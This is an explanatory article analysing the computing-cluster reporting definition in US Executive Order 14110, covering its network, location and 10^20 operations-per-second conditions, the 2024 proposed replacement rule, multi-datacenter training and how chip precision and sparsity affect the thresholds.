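# The computing-cluster definition in US Executive Order 14110: its terms, its critics and what followed

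## The 2023 order and its duty to report large computing clusters

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence that US President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government, and most of this one gave agencies tasks such as writing guidelines, assessing risks and testing software. But Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require private companies to report on the most powerful AI models they were developing, and to require anyone with a very large computing cluster to report it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

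A single 43-word clause in the order defined which clusters were large enough to report. It was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition. Nearly all of its terms raise technical questions, which are easier to follow with some background on the hardware.

### Clusters and operations

Companies train and run large AI models on specialized processors, usually called AI chips or accelerators. A server holds several chips (eight, in one standard system from the chip designer Nvidia), and a cluster is a group of servers on a shared network, so that they can work on one job. To train a large model, companies split the calculation across thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, the chips are often idle until data arrives.

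*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any computing power "that can be viewed as a single system", even if its parts are far apart. It adds that AI clusters usually sit in large data centers, because distance makes communication less efficient. One of its examples is an Amazon machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip at the time of the order. The servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. By the end of May 2026, the largest AI data center, Meta's Prometheus, had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

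An operation is one elementary calculation, which in AI work is usually a multiplication or an addition. The order defines two kinds. A floating-point operation involves floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions and very large or small values. An integer operation involves only whole numbers. Engineers have traditionally measured AI training only in floating-point operations, hence the abbreviation FLOP. But Sastry and colleagues point out that developers have been moving toward simpler number formats that make each operation faster, and that integer formats may follow. The order counted both kinds, so a company could not argue that its cluster fell outside the order because it did integer arithmetic.

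Section 4.2 uses operations to measure two different things, which are easy to confuse. The figure for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, is a speed. The figure for models is 10^26 operations, the total number of calculations used to train one model, however long that takes.

Time connects the two. A cluster running at a full 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training runs achieve only part of the theoretical speed. At 34% utilization, the rate that Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, assume, the same run would take about 34 days. A slower cluster can get to the same total by running for longer. Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer could meet the model threshold with around 60,000 H100s in 90 days. (Their estimate leaves some margin. At the H100's usual 16-bit rating, the product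 comes to about 1.6 × 10^26.)

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* compares 10^26 operations with the training of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, which took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 as many. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found no model officially reported above 10^26 as of July 2024. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

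### The two reporting duties

The Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 1 November. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose both duties.

The duty on model developers is in 4.2(a)(i). It applies to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that its developer trained on broad data, that has at least tens of billions of parameters, and that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Helping non-experts make biological weapons is one of its examples. These companies had to report on an ongoing basis, and in some detail:

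- their current and planned training activities, with the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting them;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its outputs, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and any steps taken in response.

The duty on cluster holders, in section 4.2(a)(ii), covered more parties than the duty on model developers but required much less information. It applied to companies, individuals and organizations of any kind that "acquire, develop, or possess a potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the acquisition, development or possession, including the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The section did not require them to describe what the cluster was for, who rented time on it or how they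 secured it. A cloud company with no AI models of its own could therefore have to report its cluster, while a developer that rented all its computing might have to report only on its models.

Both duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defense. An executive order can bind private parties only if the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power, and Morrison Foerster expected argument in the coming months over whether the act authorized these duties. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. The drafters evidently had that definition in mind, since section 4.2(a) of the order names "the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure" among its purposes.

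The day after the 90 days ran out, the administration announced that both duties were in force. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), describes the hardware to report as "large computing clusters able to train these systems", where "these systems" are the most powerful AI models. This shows more plainly than anything in section 4.2 that the government was interested in clusters because of the models they could produce.

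One reason to ask about hardware as well as models is that hardware is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical goods that officials can count, in buildings that use a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes computing power unusually easy to detect and measure. A developer also needs access to a large cluster to train a powerful model, so a list of large clusters shows which organizations could build or host the next one, including any that have reported no plans to do so.

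Sastry and colleagues conceded that regulators can learn only so much about how chips are used from their location and ownership, because most developers rent them. They also warned that sensitive computing data disclosed to regulators could become a prime target for espionage. Heim and colleagues expected the reports to be useful mainly for identifying the companies that would matter to later regulation, and noted that the threshold was too high to capture every cluster capable of training a frontier model.

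### The interim definition

Section 4.2(b) contains the test for each duty. For models, it is training with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data are primarily biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters, it is the interim definition, which sets three conditions that a cluster has to meet together:

1. **Location.** The cluster has "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter".
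2. **Network.** The machines are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". A gigabit is a billion bits, and "transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of other machines links them, even without a direct line between the two.
3. **Capacity.** The cluster's "theoretical maximum computing capacity" is 10^20 operations per second, and both integer and floating-point operations count. The definition then adds three more words, "for training AI".

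The capacity condition concerns the hardware's maximum possible performance. Heim and colleagues call this theoretical compute, as opposed to empirical compute, which is measured while the chips are running. The theoretical figure is much easier to obtain because an owner can calculate it from the number of chips and their specifications, without monitoring anyone's work. However, it overstates what a cluster achieves in practice.

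Section 4.2(c) repeats the cluster test almost word for word. This section deals with foreign customers of US cloud companies and rests on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Here the test helps define which training runs a cloud company would have to report. Until the Commerce Secretary decided otherwise, a run counted if it needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met all three of the test's conditions.

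The 10^20 figure and the order's other technical conditions applied only until the Commerce Secretary defined new ones. Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the conditions for both models and clusters, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence.

The order set a fixed speed threshold and relied on officials to keep updating it. There was good reason to plan for updates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. At that pace, the leading machine is sixteen times as fast after three years, and a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary clusters. The study's own definition of an AI supercomputer avoids this problem because it is relative. A system qualifies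 if it had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance when it started operating.

The Secretary had 90 days to impose the reporting duties, but section 4.2(b) set no deadline for defining their scope. The interim clause was the only published test that cluster owners had until a proposed replacement came out in September 2024.

### Two details of the wording

The reporting duty in section 4.2(a)(ii) covers anyone with a "potential large-scale computing cluster", but the definition in section 4.2(b)(ii) omits "potential" and describes "any computing cluster" that meets the three conditions. The order doesn't explain the difference. "Potential" might cover clusters that are still under construction, although the verbs "acquire" and "develop" seem to do that already. It might also cover machines that would meet the conditions if their owner connected them differently, which would make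 the duty far broader. It seems most likely that the word merely echoes the "potential dual-use foundation models" of the neighboring paragraph, where it makes more sense because nobody can be sure what an unfinished model will be able to do. Still, nothing in the text rules out the broader readings.

The order also words its thresholds differently. A model has to exceed 10^26 operations, and the network has to run at "over" 100 Gbit/s, but the capacity threshold is simply 10^20. The sensible reading is "at least 10^20", because a larger cluster also has that much capacity. On that reading, the order covers a cluster rated at exactly 10^20, but not one whose links run at exactly 100 Gbit/s.

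Summaries of the order often miss that its capacity condition includes clusters at exactly 10^20 operations per second. Both Sastry and colleagues and Heim and colleagues give the condition as "more than" 10^20, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses "exceeding". That paper also attributes to the order a network speed of 300 Gbit/s, which comes from the 2024 proposed rule. The capacity error is harmless in practice, as hardly any cluster will have a capacity of exactly 10^20. The network error is more serious, because a cluster with 200 Gbit/s links meets the order's network condition but not the proposed rule's.

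### What the conditions leave open

Section 3 of the order defines 33 terms, including "crime forecasting" and "self-healing network", but not "computing cluster", "machine" or "datacenter". An owner applying the location condition in 2023 had to decide whether several buildings on one campus were a single datacenter, and how to treat a building that housed machines belonging to different companies.

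The network condition has similar gaps. It gives a speed but doesn't specify which link to measure, which could be the connection to each chip, to each server, or between the switches that join rows of servers. It also isn't clear how far "transitively" extends a cluster when every machine in a building has some route to every other.

In the week of the signing, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the order's capacity condition did not specify a precision, meaning the number of bits that represent each number. Chips are usually faster at lower precision, so the same cluster could fall on either side of 10^20 depending on which of the manufacturer's figures its owner used. Morrison Foerster's lawyers translated the threshold into around 50,000 H100s, but they relied on one speed from Nvidia's datasheet, and another speed for the same chip doubles the count. The phrase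 "for training AI" was also ambiguous. It could describe a type of calculation, a type of chip or the owner's intentions, so it was unclear whether the condition covered a company that had bought its chips only to run finished models.

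## One datacenter and one network: which machines counted together

The interim definition counted machines together only if they were in one datacenter and a fast enough network connected them. Reaching its threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take roughly 101,000 H100 chips at their dense 16-bit speed, about 989 trillion operations per second each. Other speeds on the chip's datasheet give lower counts. A cluster of 101,000 chips was about four times what Meta could fit in one of its buildings at the time, so whether it met the definition could depend on whether several buildings counted as one datacenter.

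### What "a single datacenter" covers

The order's "co-located" presumably has its everyday meaning of "placed together", although the industry also uses "colocation" for renting space in someone else's building. The drafters had no obvious federal definition of "data center" to borrow because, as the newsletter Slow Boring points out, it isn't really a regulatory category for the federal government. The Federal Register's text uses "datacenter" for the place and "data center" for the networking a few words later.

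A single hall full of one company's machines, or a single building with several halls, meets the condition on any reading. The big training clusters of 2023 were like this. Meta (2025) says it designed a cluster to use all the power available in a building, typically a few tens of megawatts at most. The company built two such clusters in late 2023, each with about 24,000 H100s.

Meta's next cluster was harder to classify. The company's data centers usually stand in groups of five or more identical buildings, and it emptied five of them to make one cluster of 129,000 H100s. The cluster has a theoretical peak of about 1.28 × 10^20 operations per second at the dense 16-bit rating, or about 2.6 × 10^19 per building if Meta spread the chips evenly. With that even split, no single building reaches the order's threshold of 10^20, but the group exceeds it by more than a quarter if "datacenter" means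 a campus.

Meta's vocabulary supports both readings. The company calls the five buildings "production data centers", but *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar Meta site as one "150 MW datacenter". That site has five buildings of around 30 megawatts each and 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Meta rates 72 of these chips at 360 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, a figure that appears to include sparsity. Even at that generous rating, each building would have only about 8.3 × 10^19 operations per second, while the whole site would have about 4.2 × 10^20.

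Counting a whole campus as one datacenter fits the order's purpose better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which describes Meta's training network, states that a cluster of more than 100,000 chips "inevitably spans multiple datacenter (DC) buildings". If that is right, a building-by-building test would have excluded nearly every H100 cluster large enough to reach the threshold at the chip's 16-bit rating. The argument for counting each building separately is that "single" and "physically co-located" must exclude something, and that a building has clearer boundaries than a campus. Even so, a cautious owner would have reported the whole campus as a single cluster.

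Shared buildings raise a different problem, because the order does not say whether to count different tenants' machines together. Suppose two companies each keep 60,000 H100s in a building that belongs to a third. All 120,000 chips are in a single datacenter, and the location condition does not mention ownership. However, the reporting duty falls on whoever acquires, develops or possesses a cluster. Neither tenant possesses the other's machines, and neither would normally know how many there are, so the sensible course is to count each tenant's machines separately.

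Conversely, one company can have several landlords at one site. Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, occupies ordinary data center buildings, weatherproof tents and rented facilities next door. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, a page that tracks the site from satellite images and permits, names the data center companies QTS and Vantage as owners of some of the buildings, which extend the full length of a business park. It estimates that the site had the computing power of 536,000 H100s by the end of August 2026. For May it gives 419,000, well below the earlier Epoch AI estimate of about 760,000. By its figures, each of the four tents that came into use over the summer holds the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s, which would be far below the threshold at 16 bits if the tent were counted alone.

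In ordinary speech, two sites a few kilometers apart are two datacenters, however fast the cable between them. But there is no clear distance at which a spread-out campus becomes two neighboring datacenters. Slow Boring gives the example of two data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, which NTT calls VA-1 and VA-2. A Greek restaurant and a concrete-coatings business stand between them. Being close together is also not enough to make two sites one datacenter. Google's site in New Albany is across the street from Meta's, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

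### Transitive connection

The network condition uses an idea from graph theory, the study of points joined by lines. Each machine is a point, and a line joins any two machines with a link of over 100 Gbit/s between them. Two machines are transitively connected if a path along the lines leads from one to the other, in any number of steps. This divides the machines into separate groups, called connected components, and an owner adds up the capacity within each group.

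Suppose four servers in one room, A, B, C and D, each have 4 units of capacity, and the reporting threshold is 10 units. A 400 Gbit/s cable joins A to B, a 200 Gbit/s cable joins B to C, and a 100 Gbit/s cable joins C to D.

- With a requirement of over 100 Gbit/s, A, B and C form one group. No cable runs from A to C, but both have a fast link to B. The group has 12 units, so the owner has to report it. D is outside, because its only link runs at exactly 100.
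- With a requirement of over 300 Gbit/s, the link between B and C no longer counts. The largest group is A and B, with 8 units, and the owner has nothing to report.

The condition needs the word "transitively" because servers in a large cluster rarely have cables to each other. They plug into switches, which pass the data on. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a Meta network in which one layer of switches joins the chips in a rack, a second joins the racks in a zone, and a third joins the zones. Without "transitively", a reader could take the condition to require direct links and conclude that no two servers in the building were connected.

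Raising the required speed removes lines from the graph, so it can split groups but not merge them. Removing the location condition allows lines between sites, so the reverse is true.

Almost all the machines in a modern AI datacenter are linked by networks fast enough to meet the order's 100 Gbit/s requirement. The site that Ardestani and colleagues describe has two networks. A back-end network gives each chip 800 Gbit/s for exchanging training data, and a front-end network gives each chip another 200 Gbit/s for general traffic. Two training clusters with separate back-end networks would therefore count as one under the order if they shared a front-end network like this. Smaller systems have the same arrangement. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a cluster with 504 chips, lists a 400 Gbit/s training network and a 200 Gbit/s storage network. Because such fast links were so common,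 the location condition mostly determined where a cluster stopped.

### Per cable, per chip or per server

The order gives a speed of over 100 Gbit/s but doesn't specify what has to reach it. The table shows how the result changes for three real machines and a hypothetical one. It counts only the network between servers.

| Server | Per cable (Gbit/s) | Per chip (Gbit/s) | Per server (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
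| Nvidia B200 server: 8 chips, eight 400 Gbit/s ports | 400 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Meta GB200 server: 2 chips, four 400 Gbit/s ports | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Invented server: 8 chips, four 200 Gbit/s ports | 200 | 100 | 800 |
| TX-GAIN server: 2 chips, one 25 Gbit/s port | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |

The choice makes no difference for the first two machines, because every figure is over 300. The invented server passes the order's test when measured per cable or per server but fails when measured per chip, because 100 is not "over 100". Under the proposed rule's 300 Gbit/s threshold, it passes only per server. TX-GAIN, a Lincoln Laboratory research cluster described in *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), fails on all three measures. With 632 chips, it is also far too small to approach the capacity threshold.

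A fourth possibility is to add up the bandwidth of all the servers' links. TX-GAIN's 316 servers have one 25 Gbit/s link each, which makes 7,900 Gbit/s in total. Even a slow network would then easily meet the condition if it had enough servers, so the condition would exclude no cluster of interest.

Applying the speed requirement to each cable seems closest to the text. "Transitively connected" describes a chain of links, and a speed requirement for a chain most naturally applies to each link. Manufacturers also rate network equipment by port speed, so an owner could check the figure against an invoice.

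It does not, however, account for how many machines share a link. Engineers often give the upper layers of a network less capacity than the machines below could use all at once, which is called oversubscription. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* gives the ratio between zones as 7 to 1 in the network Meta built for its Llama 3 models, and 2.8 to 1 in the later design. If every chip had a 400 Gbit/s link and they all sent data to another zone at once, each would get about 57 Gbit/s in the older network and 143 in the newer one. If the order's 100 Gbit/s figure meant the speed each chip could rely on, the Llama 3 network would count as separate zones rather than one cluster, even though it is in a single building and all its ports run at 400 Gbit/s.

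The same arithmetic applies between buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a layer of large switches, with 800 Gbit/s ports, that joins the networks of different buildings and regions. Links up to this layer are typically oversubscribed by about 4.5 to 1. If all chips were sending traffic to other buildings at once, a chip with an 800 Gbit/s link would have about 178 Gbit/s, which is above the order's threshold but below the proposed rule's. Measured per cable, the connection exceeds both thresholds.

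Neither text limits delay, which matters to training as much as speed does. In Meta's network, a message to another building takes about 30 times as long to arrive as one within the same rack. A link can carry 800 Gbit/s and still have a long delay, because speed measures how much data arrives each second, not how soon the first of it arrives.

### Where 100 Gbit/s stood in 2023

In 2023, the relevant standard speeds for a large cluster's network equipment were 100, 200 and 400 Gbit/s. No common product fell between 100 and 200, so "over 100" meant 200 or more in practice. New training clusters were already faster than 200. Meta's two H100 clusters used 400 Gbit/s networks, one Ethernet and one InfiniBand (the two main types), according to *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025). The order's figure was therefore low enough to include any up-to-date training cluster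 and many older ones, but it excluded general-purpose networks at 100 Gbit/s and below.

The word "over" rules out a link of exactly 100 Gbit/s, and the drafters almost certainly meant the speed the industry uses to name the link. A 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link would exceed the threshold if one counted the extra bits that the equipment adds to encode the data, which bring the rate to 103.125 Gbit/s, or added the traffic in both directions, which gives 200 Gbit/s.

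The phrase "data center networking" is harder to interpret, because engineers often reserve it for the network that joins servers or larger blocks, excluding the special links between chips inside a block. In a description of a large training job, Google Cloud separates the "inter-chip interconnect" within a pod of 256 Google chips from the "data center networking" between pods. The technical report *Gemma* (2024) makes the same distinction for a model that Google trained on 16 such pods. Nvidia's equivalent of the inter-chip interconnect is NVLink. In the cluster that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, NVLink gives each chip 1.8 terabytes per second (14,400 Gbit/s), counting both directions, inside a rack of 72 chips, compared with 400 Gbit/s between racks.

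If "data center networking" is read as engineers use it, the fastest links in the building would not count toward the condition. This would seldom change the result, because the machines in a pod or rack normally also connect to the ordinary network. But a system whose chips communicated over very fast special links, and whose servers had only 100 Gbit/s Ethernet, would meet or fail the condition depending on what the term meant.

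### The proposed rule: 300 Gbit/s and no location condition

BIS published its draft replacement on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register 2024). The draft regulation keeps transitive connection but raises the required speed to "greater than 300 Gbit/s" and drops the words about physical co-location in a single datacenter. The explanatory part of the same notice says "networking of over 300 Gbit/s", without "data center" before it. The regulation's wording would have been binding if BIS had made the rule final.

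The next table compares the two tests, applying the speed to each cable.

| Machines | Interim definition | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| One building, 400 Gbit/s training network | Count together | Count together |
| One building, 200 Gbit/s training network | Count together | Count separately |
| One building, two 400 Gbit/s networks joined only by a shared 200 Gbit/s network | Count together | Count as two groups |
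| Several buildings on a campus, links of 400 Gbit/s or more | Count together if a campus is one datacenter | Count together |
| Sites in different states, dedicated links of 400 Gbit/s or more | Count separately | Count together if long-distance links are "data center networking" |

The higher speed excludes clusters built on 200 Gbit/s equipment, but the change would have released few owners of such clusters from reporting, if any. 200 Gbit/s was a usual speed for clusters of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip before the H100. At the A100's dense 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second, a cluster would need about 320,000 chips to reach 10^20. The largest system in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* as of June 2024 had about 25,000 chips, all of them H100s.

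The proposed rule would have had more effect on sites with several training networks. For example, one building might hold two groups of 60,000 H100s, each with its own 400 Gbit/s network, and a general network of 200 Gbit/s serving both. Under the order, they would count as one cluster with a capacity of about 1.19 × 10^20. Under the proposed rule, they would count as two clusters of about 5.9 × 10^19 each, and neither would be reportable at that rating. The proposed rule's treatment is arguably better, since machines that share only a general-purpose network are less useful for a single training job.

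Dropping the location condition would instead have let more machines count together. Meta's five buildings with 129,000 H100s would have counted as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough, however "datacenter" was defined. Distant sites could have counted as one cluster too. Companies that already had a reportable cluster at each site would still have had to report, but they would have reported one large cluster instead of several.

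The proposed rule did not replace the old boundary, though, and a chain of fast links can connect machines that are far apart. A cloud company's sites commonly share a private long-distance network. If that network counts, all the company's connected sites could form a single cluster, including machines that never work on the same job. The phrase "data center networking" may have been enough to prevent this, since engineers normally call the connection between distant sites a wide-area network. The version in the explanatory part uses only "networking", which has no such limit.

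BIS gave no reason for either change. It wrote in its notice that it "has included the technical conditions specified in E.O. 14110", just before setting out a cluster test that differs from the order's. It invited comments on the new parameters but didn't list what was new about them.

Any explanation is therefore inference. The most likely reason for removing the location wording is that companies had begun to train across buildings and sites, so a test confined to one datacenter would miss some of the machines training a single model. That may also explain the new speed. Without location, the network had to define the cluster, and a threshold between 200 and 400 Gbit/s separates dedicated training networks from most general-purpose ones. There was no common 300 Gbit/s product, so "over 300" meant 400 or more for each cable. Alternatively, BIS may just have wanted to keep pace with newer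 equipment.

### Training one model at several sites

Companies spread training over several sites for practical reasons. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an industry analysis, lists construction times, permits, regulations and power supply among the limits on what one site can hold. It describes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as already carrying out plans to train across several campuses.

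Google discussed training across multiple data centers within weeks of the order. In December 2023 it launched the Gemini family of models, and the Data Center Dynamics article *Training Gemini* reported that Google had trained the largest one this way. Google declined to say how many locations it used. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same practice for a later generation, trained synchronously, with all the chips in step, on several 8,960-chip pods "distributed across multiple datacenters".

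Google quotes 459 trillion 16-bit operations per second for this chip, the TPU v5p, which gives one pod a peak of about 4.1 × 10^18. It would take 25 pods to reach the order's threshold. Under the interim definition, Google would count the pods in each datacenter separately. Under the proposed rule, it would count them all together if the links between the datacenters ran at over 300 Gbit/s and qualified as data center networking. The report's description gives neither the number of pods nor the speed of those links, so an outsider can't tell whether the two tests would have given different results.

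In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked a new site near Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, sites in different states can work together to train one model, and the company spread them out because of where land and power were available. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

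Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a single network within each site that can connect hundreds of thousands of chips at 800 Gbit/s. To link the sites, Microsoft has built a dedicated optical network, which it calls an AI WAN (wide-area network). Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI group, has said it can carry up to 400 terabits per second, as quoted on the web page *Multicluster training*. According to the same page, OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster.

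Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has the computing power of about 769,000 H100s, more than seven times the order's threshold at 16 bits. If the order had still been in force, Microsoft would have had to report that site regardless of its connection to Wisconsin. The interim definition covers any cluster that "has" a qualifying set of machines in one datacenter, so a cluster is still covered if it also has machines elsewhere.

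Under the proposed rule, the two sites form one cluster if a long-distance network like the AI WAN can be "data center networking". Otherwise they count separately, as they would have under the order. If they do form one cluster, it might also include older supercomputers and Microsoft's data centers around the world, because Microsoft writes that the Atlanta site is connected to those too. Microsoft's name for the network suggests that it is not data center networking, but the company's claim that the sites operate together as a "superfactory" supports treating them as one cluster.

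Training a model across several sites doesn't always require fast links between them. In conventional distributed training, all parts of the system exchange results after each small step and wait until the exchange is complete. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google method that divides the chips into "islands". Each island trains by itself for longer stretches and exchanges updates with the others in the background, so a failure in one doesn't stop the rest. In a simulation with eight datacenters, the conventional method needed 198 Gbit/s between sites and the new one needed 0.84. In experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy on the test questions was almost the same, at 64.4% and 64.1%.

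Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. It presents the method as a way to keep training through hardware failures, use idle chips wherever they are and combine old and new chips in one job. Both cluster tests would count each region's machines separately. The order's other duty would have been unaffected, because its limit of 10^26 operations applies to the whole training run, wherever the chips are. It's unclear how far the method extends to the largest models. A model of 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and Douillard describes the traditional, tightly linked approach as highly effective for today's leading models.

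### How Epoch AI decides what is one cluster

Researchers who count clusters have to settle the same questions, and they can't demand answers from owners. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study by Epoch AI researchers and others, considered four boundaries: a single building, a single campus, a fixed distance such as two or five miles, and no limit as long as the machines could train a large model together.

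It grouped machines by campus rather than by building, because well-connected chips may be spread over several buildings. A fixed distance was impractical because the researchers didn't know the exact location of most systems, and the test with no distance limit would have required details of networks that companies almost never publish. The campus test is close to the broader reading of the order's "single datacenter", and the researchers chose it largely because of what they could find out. BIS could compel owners to answer, so it had less reason to worry about missing data.

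Epoch AI applies the rule in its public database through a field headed "Single cluster?". According to its documentation, the answer is yes if the source clearly implies one system on a continuous campus "without significant physical separation", with a high-bandwidth network joining the machines. Epoch AI sets no minimum network speed. When the study came out, the researchers had marked 20 entries as unclear and another 8 as probably spread over several sites. They found the question especially hard to answer for companies' systems and for systems in China.

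The study is also more lenient about networks than the order was. It includes systems that have enough theoretical performance but may lack an adequate network, because an owner can replace the network for around 10–20% of the system's total cost. This is a fair objection to any fixed network-speed threshold, since a group of chips with slow links is outside the order's test until the owner upgrades the links, even though the expensive part is already there.

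Epoch AI uses a looser rule for its separate list of data centers. It counts one or more nearby buildings as a single data center if they contain AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network joins them. As a rule of thumb, "nearby" means less than 10 kilometers apart, but there is no hard limit. Under this rule, Prometheus counts as one data center even though it includes tents and has several landlords, while Google's site across the street counts as a separate one. Microsoft's sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin are much too far apart to count as one, however fast the link between them.

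## Ten to the twentieth operations per second: precision, sparsity and theoretical peak

After deciding which machines count together, an owner adds up their speeds and compares the total with 10^20 operations per second. For the H100 the threshold could be about 25,000 chips or about 101,000, depending on which line of Nvidia's data sheet the owner used.

### How to calculate a theoretical peak

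A cluster's theoretical peak is the number of chips times the maker's stated maximum speed for each, which the maker calculates from the chip's circuits and clock speed. Nvidia's A100 has 432 Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI work. Each can do 256 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, so it counts as two operations. Multiplying 432 by 256, by 2 and by 1.41 billion gives about 312 trillion operations per second, the figure on Nvidia's A100 data sheet.

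Theoretical peak can be calculated without running the chip. In a technical introduction to the A100, Nvidia notes that its peak rates assume the "boost clock", the chip's top clock speed, whether or not a busy chip can hold it. An owner could therefore rate a cluster before the first server arrived, and an official could check the figure against the purchase order and the data sheet. This suited a duty covering anyone who acquired or was developing a cluster, since an unfinished cluster has no performance to measure. Using theoretical peak also meant that an owner could not get under the threshold by running inefficient software.

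The method works only if everyone takes the same speed from the data sheet.

### Several speeds for one chip

A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Chips process shorter numbers faster because they take up less memory and need simpler circuits, but each result contains a larger rounding error. Eight-bit numbers are still precise enough for many of the calculations in training. DeepL, a translation company that trains its own language models with them, compares the loss of precision to giving the age of the Earth to within 43 million years.

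Data sheets label each speed with a number format. FP16 and BF16 are two ways of storing a floating-point number in 16 bits, FP8 and FP4 are shorter floating-point formats, and INT8 and INT4 are integers of 8 and 4 bits.

Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have also been able to exploit sparsity, skipping multiplications by zero if two numbers in every group of four are zero. This doubles the advertised speed, because the figure includes the skipped multiplications. A network that hasn't been pruned to fit this pattern gets no benefit.

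Data sheets often list only the doubled figure. Nvidia's page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, both with sparsity. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of a 10^26 training run, he halved the 8-bit figure because, as he explains in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, sparsity "generally isn't relevant for training". He added that the data sheet doesn't contain enough information to work this out: "you just have to know!" An early H100 data sheet, NVIDIA (2024), does have a footnote giving the speeds without sparsity as half those shown, and Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university help page, repeats the point. Neither specifies which figure applies to training.

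The H100's speed at 16 bits with sparsity is easily confused with its dense speed at 8 bits, because both are 1,979 trillion operations per second. In 2023, lawyers at Morrison Foerster estimated that reaching the threshold would take around 50,000 H100s. That is right for dense 8-bit arithmetic, but dense 16-bit arithmetic would take about twice as many.

The next table gives the number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second, to three significant figures. The B200, GB200, B300 and GB300 belong to the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's, and Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. The speeds come from the A100 and H100 data sheets, Nvidia's specifications for its eight-chip systems, and its pages for the 72-chip GB200 and GB300 racks.

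| Chip | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense | 8-bit, sparse | 4-bit, dense | 4-bit, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 321,000 | 160,000 (integer) | 80,100 (integer) | 80,100 (integer) | 40,100 (integer) |
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | 25,300 | none | none |
| B200 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 | 11,100 | 5,560 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| B300 | 44,400 | 22,200 | 11,100 | 7,410 | 5,560 |
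| GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 6,670 | 5,000 |
| Rubin (preliminary) | 25,000 | 5,710 | not listed | 2,860 | 2,000 |

The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, and the A100 has no floating-point format shorter than 16 bits. For the GB200 and GB300, the table counts each Blackwell processor as one chip. Nvidia also sells these processors in pairs as a "superchip", so the number of superchips needed would be half the number in the table.

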